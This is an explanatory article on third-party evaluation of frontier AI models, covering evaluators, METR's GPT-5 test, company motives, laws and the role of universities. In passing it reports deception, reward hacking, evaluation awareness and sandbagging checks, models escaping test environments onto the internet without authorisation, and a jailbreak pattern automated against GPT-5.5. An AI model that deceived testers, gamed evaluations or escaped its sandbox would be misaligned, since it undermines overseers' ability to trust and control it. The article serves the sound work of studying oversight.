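# Third-party evaluation of AI models and the contribution of academic groups

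## What a third-party evaluation is and who carries it out

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, by an organisation that neither built the model nor buys it. Most of these evaluations concern frontier models, the most capable at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Evaluators examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and refusals that limit what a released model will do. Evaluators publish their findings in their own reports, or the company includes them in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

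AI companies do most of the testing of their own models. They have the model first, know how they trained it, and own the computers, but they also want to sell it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest and point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Customers test models too, but a hospital that tries a chatbot before buying it learns whether the chatbot suits that hospital, and has little reason to publish the result.

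Contractors are harder to classify. Who chooses the method and draws the conclusions is a better test than who pays, since OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains. OpenAI's system card for its model GPT-5 (2025) describes both a contractor and a third-party evaluator. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, did contract work by helping OpenAI write questions about the creation of biological threats, which OpenAI then used in its own tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was a third-party evaluator because it ran its own tests on the same model and reached its own findings.

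### Benchmarks, red teams, reviews and audits

People use the words "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, for at least four different jobs.

The simplest kind of third-party evaluation is running a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the reasoning version of GPT-5 averaged 41.4% over ten runs by SecureBio. OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 42.0%. Human experts, each answering a subset of questions matched to their own knowledge, scored 22.6%. Without this human baseline, the models' scores would be hard to interpret. But a model could double the experts' score and still be of little help with laboratory work if the questions test book knowledge and not practical skill. This is a concern about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A score also loses its value if there is contamination,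 meaning that the questions or answers were in the model's training data or accessible to it during the test.

Red teaming means attacking a model to find failures. Before the GPT-5 launch, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards before release. This kind of red teaming produces a list of weaknesses, and a short list may only mean that the attackers ran out of time. Organizations define the term differently, so readers have to check what the testers did. OpenAI uses it only for stress-testing safeguards, and uses "subject-matter expert probing" for asking biologists to try out scenarios and rate how much the model helps. The British government's AI Security Institute counts both as red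 teaming in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

In a methodology review, the outside assessors may never test the model themselves. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained a copy as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. Few organisations outside the big AI companies can run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its procedure and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down. A review can also assess a company's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning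 threshold.

An audit is more demanding than any of these. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. By their definition, a frontier AI audit does both, using non-public information to check the company's claims and compare its practices with a stated standard. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They acknowledge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

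After METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude, some people took it for an auditor. In 2024 it published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct them, which said "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release. METR also had limited access to GPT-4. It had several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further on particular tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer inputs.

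The third-party evaluation of GPT-4 did not meet the usual expectations of an audit, because the evaluator did not examine the version on sale and was not free to object in public. The AI Security Institute is cautious about its own evaluations, and considers the science too young for them to certify that a system is safe.

### Who the evaluators are

Nonprofits built the field's reputation. METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Donations fund it, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept large amounts of free model use from them. Other nonprofits concentrate on one danger, as SecureBio does with biology. Apollo Research looks for deception. It ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5 and found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3, in scenarios it had designed to provoke them. Transluce builds tools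 for examining how models behave. A nonprofit can study one risk for years even if no one will pay for the results. It can also evaluate models without an invitation from the developer, though METR does so less often than one might expect. Of the fifteen evaluation reports on METR's page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three all concern Chinese models.

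Government institutes have information about national security threats that no private body can get. This matters most for weapons and cyberattacks, where a realistic test depends on knowing what attackers are trying to do and what stops them. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, their tests before release have found problems that developers then fixed. The UK institute also provides a free framework, Inspect, that lets outside groups build a harness without starting from scratch. A harness is the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Early evaluations mostly questioned a model as a chatbot user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), but testing a model that acts on a computer requires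 a harness.

Commercial firms bring staff and money. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, specialises in hacking. It set GPT-5 a series of cyberattack challenges, and the model solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. OpenAI has disclosed that an error in Irregular's set-up let models reach the public internet during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from it. Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on models from many companies and publishes the comparison. The largest newcomer is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. For comparison, METR announced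 in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a very large sum for a nonprofit.

University groups are mostly missing from accounts of testing before release. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI who had tested its models, the company named the US and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, but no university. Academic groups do contribute through benchmarks that developers use. The GPT-5 system card reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, which derives from a programming benchmark by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, and on BBQ, a test of social bias from New York University. An academic group can build such a test using only publicly available models, without asking permission, and publish every question and result. It can also consult physicians, lawyers or psychologists at the same university. But it usually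 has no more access to the models than the public does, and Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at universities, regard tests done with that level of access as valuable but insufficient.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's test of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 shows how a third-party evaluation is arranged. METR already had a relationship with OpenAI because it had been testing the company's models since GPT-4. A new evaluator would have to build that relationship first. The next step was paperwork, since OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and reserves the right to review and approve what they publish.

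OpenAI then gave its outside assessors early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its development. According to OpenAI's system card, METR's work lasted three weeks, and for some tests METR could read the model's reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR had decided to look for three dangers: that the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, that it could deceive its developers about its abilities or sabotage their work, and that it could copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control.

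The central measurement was the model's time horizon, the length of software task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, so on this evidence alone it might have been no better than o3 or might have had a time horizon three times as long. The estimate was still precise enough for METR to judge whether GPT-5 was anywhere near a dangerous level of capability, because even the top of the interval looked far below that level.

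A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. METR checked GPT-5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, by having another AI model read 789 runs, and found no clear evidence of it. When METR's staff read runs themselves, they found evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. GPT-5 sometimes changed its approach according to the kind of test it thought it was in, and it once correctly named the METR task it was doing. METR also caught it reward hacking, which means scoring well through shortcuts that the evaluator did not intend.

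METR asked OpenAI about aspects of GPT-5 that no outside test could reveal. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the list of questions an "assurance checklist". Among other things, OpenAI answered that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. The second answer matters for elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, because METR's scores would be too low if OpenAI's engineers could get much better performance from GPT-5 than METR could. The answers gave METR much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release tests. However, they came from the company under test, and OpenAI's account mentions no independent check of them. By the definitions of Brundage and colleagues, METR evaluated the model but did not verify what the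 company told it.

METR judged all three dangers unlikely, even if capabilities improved again by about as much as they had from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI reviewed the report for confidentiality and accuracy, METR published it on 7 August 2025, and the system card included a summary. METR added that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because these dangers begin when a company uses a model internally or someone steals it, rather than at launch.

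The routine has since changed only in its details. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested the following June, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the post.

### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

Third-party evaluation in its present form began in March 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, published its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI classed that work as part of its red teaming. Governments became involved that autumn. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began building its team in November 2023. Within about a year it had published results on four large language models, started testing others before release, and signed an agreement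 to work with its new American counterpart. Both institutes have since changed their names, the British one in February 2025. Throughout this period, outside teams usually got a model for a few weeks shortly before launch, as METR did with GPT-5.

In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to allow embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. They can observe a model during training and question the people who make decisions about it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also cites a White House accord on outside evaluation, announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. Anthropic had used its right of redaction, which lets a company have information removed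 from an evaluator's report, on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he was glad to see it happen at all. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

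## Why AI companies let outsiders test their models

AI companies invited outside testers before any law required it, and they have since published their reasons. The earliest of the three main accounts is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. OpenAI published its own account three months later, and Anthropic followed in October 2026. Their reasons are mostly sound. Most of them are also good for business, which helps predict which kinds of testing a company will welcome.

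### Knowledge the company lacks

Outsiders know things that a software company does not. The Frontier Model Forum points to highly specialised and classified subjects, where a company may lack both the data and the experts to test its own model.

OpenAI gives an example from biology. Before releasing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent (a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer), it gave specialists a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. Each specialist worked through a realistic scenario of their own with the model. They then scored how much it would help a novice and an expert like themselves, and noted where it gave usable step-by-step help and where it only summarised. OpenAI used this information, which a fixed list of questions could not have produced, in its assessments for both launches.

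This reason favours university groups more than the other reasons do, because medical schools and law faculties already employ the experts a company would otherwise have to find. Using outside experts also suits companies' budgets, since a company that needs a virologist for three weeks before a launch has little reason to employ one all year. The Forum lists extra capacity during busy testing periods as a benefit in itself.

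Some outside evaluation is close to ordinary contracting. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's programme of November 2026. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

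### A check on the company's own conclusions

OpenAI's second reason is to guard against "self-confirmation". People who have built a model and want to release it may be too quick to accept a weak test that gives the answer they expected.

The Forum describes two remedies. Outsiders can repeat the company's own test, which tends to expose coding errors, biased scoring and results that change with small differences in the prompt. Or they can test the same claim with their own method, which can expose a mistake in the company's whole approach. The Forum recommends the second remedy mainly for models near a dangerous level of capability, and suggests a limited check of the company's work may be enough for the rest. This is somewhat circular, because outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own tests to know how near a model is to that level.

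Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI has let METR stress-test the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour by its models, and has provisionally agreed to a second exercise.

Weaknesses in companies' published test reports are another reason for outside testing. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined the results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic cited as evidence that their models were not too dangerous. The models often did well on the tests, and the companies seldom explained why the results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was nearing the end of its usefulness, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that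 o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not say what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' elicitation was poor, so their models looked weaker than they were. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's test, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain the gap. Researchers also repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set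 from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's original tests could not have shown that.

Stein-Perlman calls these elicitation examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. Newer models have also replaced all the ones he discussed. The complaint about weak arguments is less dated. In May 2026 METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Because Anthropic was expected to revise the report, METR also published a second review that anticipated the changes, but it recommended reading the first.

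### Evidence that has to stay secret

An evaluator can also vouch for evidence that a company will not publish. Anthropic presents this as the main purpose of its new arrangements. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The arrangements let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

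When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR tried to tell readers when a conclusion depended on information they could not see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the full text of its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, including passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

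This is useful to anyone who trusts METR more than Anthropic, but METR can't always check what it is told. In the 2025 review, it had to assume good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers, and a company that tried to mislead the reviewers might well have succeeded.

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research required more trust from readers because parts of it were redacted. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anyone who fears a race to build more powerful AI would see that as a safety reason, but a company protecting its lead over competitors would say the same thing, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could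 not discuss. But much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

### Governments, customers and the public

Anthropic called for outside testing well before it offered evaluators workspace. In an earlier policy statement, it described the tests it had committed to running and called such testing insufficient because it relied on companies governing themselves.

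The larger promises of September 2026 came at a time of public alarm. According to NPR, Sam Altman made his after Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme, and after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Both companies' promises were voluntary, but each company had an obvious need to reassure people, and once one had offered access, the other would have looked bad without it.

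Business customers want reassurance too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed its product, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they left out. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so she benefits from demand for them. Her account is still plausible, and it implies that a favourable report can help sell a model.

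Accenture's work for Anthropic combines evaluation and sales. *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (eWeek, 2025) describes the commercial alliance the two companies announced in December 2025, which included a new Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Accenture brings Claude to its large corporate clients, who can try it in Accenture's "Innovation Hubs", according to Anthropic. Nine months after the announcement, Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate Claude. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the testing, which is reasonable. But Anthropic also holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether or not the alliance amounts to dependence, Accenture will do better if its clients think well of Claude. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem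 when it announced that it would pay Accenture, adding that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

### What is required and what is voluntary

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York flatly orders a company to hire an outside evaluator.

The EU comes closest to requiring outside testing. Under its AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, but the company may do this itself. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI of July 2025 is stricter. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, and to give those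 evaluators appropriate access.

The code lets a company go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it has made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could apply often, since few organisations can do this work to the necessary standard, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Each qualified group that is available, including those at universities, makes the exception harder to use.

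OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act. The act lets the European Commission enforce these rules from August 2026, and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that involved none would apparently comply by saying so. However, the law also requires companies to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a firm commitment to outside testing becomes legally binding once a company includes it in its framework.

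New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it lets companies decide whether to use outside evaluators.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, goes further than the state laws but has no legal force. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

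1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same from outside
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The signatories accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense. According to Mascellino, President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

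The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its auditing commitment just by signing a contract. Auditors also need a stated standard to check against, but companies may hire them a month before the standards exist.

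Desai also notes that the accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. OpenAI has made some rules for itself in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covering cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. The company presents the embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible.

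### The burden of proof

Some people who worry about AI think that outside evaluation does more harm than good. One campaigner for a ban on superintelligence argues that it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The campaigner argues that if experts cannot agree on whether a project might kill everyone, the people running it should have to prove that it won't. On this view, evaluators instead presume that companies can carry on and that charities and government institutes must show that a particular model is dangerous.

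The tests cannot prove that a model is safe either, as the AI Security Institute acknowledges about its own. The campaigner fears that the public will take evaluators' silence to mean a model is safe, especially when the evaluators depend on the companies for access. The campaigner thinks evaluation makes sense only if the law forbids dangerous models, and that the money and talent spent on evaluation would be better spent on getting such a law passed.

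Defenders of evaluation reply that the public already bears the burden of proof, because a company needs no permission where no law applies, and somebody has to persuade legislators to change that. They compare AI with medicines. American drug makers did not have to show that a new drug was safe until 1938, or that it worked until 1962. Both laws followed public disasters, and the legislators who passed them could build on earlier rules and existing institutions. On this view, evaluators are developing the methods a regulator would need to check companies' proof of safety under a stricter law.

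Evaluators concede part of the criticism. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the access evaluators had until recently as insufficient. Outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore asks for the same access as an employee.

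A more direct approach is to have the company argue for safety first. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in September 2026 for outside assessors to examine its "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, made up of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It must also include its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training rewarded deception.

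Following this pattern, Apollo's first assignment inside OpenAI is to assess four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to work against their developers and that any reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. If the evidence for a claim is too weak, Apollo can say so without having to demonstrate any danger. METR did much the same when it found Anthropic's risk report unconvincing.

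This moves some of the burden back to the company, but OpenAI still writes the safety case and decides how much risk is acceptable, and no outside assessor can stop it. The campaigner is right about the law. But the objection is weaker as a reason to give up testing, because a government that did require proof of safety would need people who could tell a good proof from a bad one.

### Schemes that protect the company

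The Center for Democracy and Technology supports careful third-party assessment, but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that required employers to commission audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs do. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for their study *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from 18.

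An AI company could get the same kind of protection from an evaluation with a narrow scope. Desai imagines a firm that agrees to test only a few safeguards and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. If the firm had also helped to design those safeguards, its verdict would be worth even less. She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent review of their work. The proposals are sensible, though they would also benefit established firms like hers.

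Evaluators have mostly responded to this worry by being open about the limits of their work. METR publicly corrected people who called it an auditor, and it now says when redactions affect its findings. Apollo has promised that its reports on OpenAI will list the questions it could not assess. But METR and Apollo have reputations to protect, and the accord does not require these practices, so an auditor hired to meet the December deadline could ignore them all.

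## Choosing a question a university group can answer

The claim a university group wants to make determines whether public access and a modest computing budget are enough. To show how much a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the group might need a version without safeguards and a team of biosecurity experts. It needs an ordinary account and some bilingual lawyers to show that a model gives worse legal advice in Spanish than in English. So it makes sense to write down the claim before building any test.

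### Four kinds of claim

In its guide for outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models.

Comparing models is the easiest kind of study for a university group. The evaluator gives every model the same tasks, scoring and budget, and runs them all in one harness or a small fixed set of harnesses. Public access to the models is enough, and a programmer and someone who knows statistics can do the work. Most importantly, the evaluator should change nothing halfway through. When METR added tasks to its time-horizon test and moved it to new software, it tested models again under the new set-up. A shared harness may suit some models better than others, so a comparison is poor evidence of how good any of them could be.

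To support a claim about a model's best performance, a group needs to test it with the strongest harness and the largest budget that a capable user might plausibly have. In a hacking test by the AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A group that runs out of money before performance levels off can still publish, but OpenAI recommends presenting such a result as a lower bound. A small group can therefore often show that a model is able to do something, but should rarely claim that it isn't. This work also requires engineers who are good at building harnesses and, for dangerous subjects, a model that doesn't refuse.

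Claims that a safeguard works are also easier to disprove than to prove. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, and a student with an ordinary account might find it. An evaluator can claim that a safeguard holds only after attacking it as hard as a determined expert would. The AI Security Institute's specialists found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. Few academic groups could match that work, so most should look for failures and leave it to others to certify that safeguards are robust.

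OpenAI's guide leaves open a fourth kind of claim, about a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. A model may be able to write an honest report and still tend to flatter its reader. Public access is often enough to study this, though reasoning traces help to show whether the model identified the situation as a test. The studies need computing power for many repeated runs and skill in designing good scenarios. That skill is scarce, but psychologists have long designed such scenarios for people. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, sends a model up to twelve messages of increasing pressure and records whether it takes a harmful route to its goal. In some runs the harmful tools have innocent names, which helps to show whether the model avoids them only when their names are alarming.

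Universities can contribute new methods here as well as new tests. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a formula that examiners use to relate ability to success on a question:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. But a tendency can be too strong or too weak, so the researchers, most of them at universities in Valencia and Cambridge, multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

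P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and a model does well on the question when θ is between l and u. The factor A sets the peak at 1, and a is larger when l and u are close together. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very reckless model takes the 1% chance of $500 and a slightly too cautious one takes the certain $10, and both get less on average than the 50% chance of $30 would give them.

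The researchers had GPT-4.1 estimate the limits for each question from a written scale, and then prompted models from six families to lean one way or the other. Tendencies measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and combining them with measures of ability predicted success better than either did alone. This is a promising result for an inexpensive method, but the tendencies were mild, such as introversion and a preference for red over blue, and the researchers had induced them with prompts. The result therefore does not show that the method would catch a model that hides a dangerous tendency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds scales and questions for further tendencies, which other groups can reuse.

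### What suits a university

Released models are the natural subject for a university group, especially open-weight models such as gpt-oss. A group can retrain an open-weight model, examine its internals and save the exact version, so another group can repeat the experiment years later.

Studies with human participants also suit universities, which already have ethics boards, experience of recruiting volunteers and staff who know how to run a trial. Re-analysing published results can be even cheaper, because it may not require testing a model.

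Another good choice is a risk that companies neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. Developers reported little about social harms, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and more rigorously. Part of the difference in rigour may arise because the search for outside studies kept only peer-reviewed work. The gap in coverage can still help a group choose a subject. But outsiders cannot answer some neglected questions, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, how it treated content moderators or what the model cost.

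University groups usually can't test unreleased models or retrain a large model to find out how dangerous it could become. A group without early access can build its test in advance and give it to an evaluator that has access, as long as the test doesn't depend on the details of one model. OpenAI's gpt-oss release offers another way to take part in retraining experiments.

### Reviewing an experiment you cannot repeat

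Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. They assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar computing budget. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost nothing, then trained it to do better at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and separately at hacking. The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. OpenAI considered o3 below its threshold for high risk, and this result contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

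A university could probably have managed the first step, since researchers had already removed refusals from other open-weight models. The second step relied on OpenAI's own training software and data. Even a university with the money would have got a weaker result and learned little about the worst case.

OpenAI therefore asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, to review its method. According to its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and one hour to question the paper's authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

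METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, and its account shows how a reviewer can improve an experiment without running it. o3 had beaten human experts on every biology test except ProtocolQA, in which a model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, so whether OpenAI classed a model as dangerous could depend on its ProtocolQA result. METR suggested training gpt-oss on material closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures and added the results to the training data. It also replaced a version of the test that had made models look better than they were.

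OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. When METR asked what results would count as high risk, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them. The reviewers could therefore improve the experiment but could not check the conclusion OpenAI drew from it.

A university needs a few knowledgeable people and almost no computing for such a review, but it also needs an invitation and has to accept OpenAI's usual non-disclosure agreement. A group without an invitation can still criticise a published method, though too late to influence the release.

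### A framework for dividing the work

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, propose a more general way to match evaluations to organisations. They describe four approaches to developing an evaluation:

- A government institute does all the work, which protects secrets and independence but is expensive.
- The institute works with contracted experts, which brings in specialist knowledge but takes more coordination.
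- A public body, foundation or AI company funds a third party, such as a university, to work independently. This leaves room for experiment and replication but gives the public body less control over quality.
- The AI company does it. The company has the expertise and the access, and also the conflict of interest.

The paper sets out eight criteria (nine according to its abstract) for choosing who should develop an evaluation. Four depend on the risk: the subject expertise needed, the secrecy of the information, the urgency, and how important it is that the evaluation's developer has an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four depend on the method: the access to the model, the cost, the technical skill needed, and how easily someone else can verify that the evaluation works. A government would first use the criteria to identify who is capable of developing the evaluation, then choose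 among them by speed and independence. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the government should also ask itself whether it would notice a bad evaluation.

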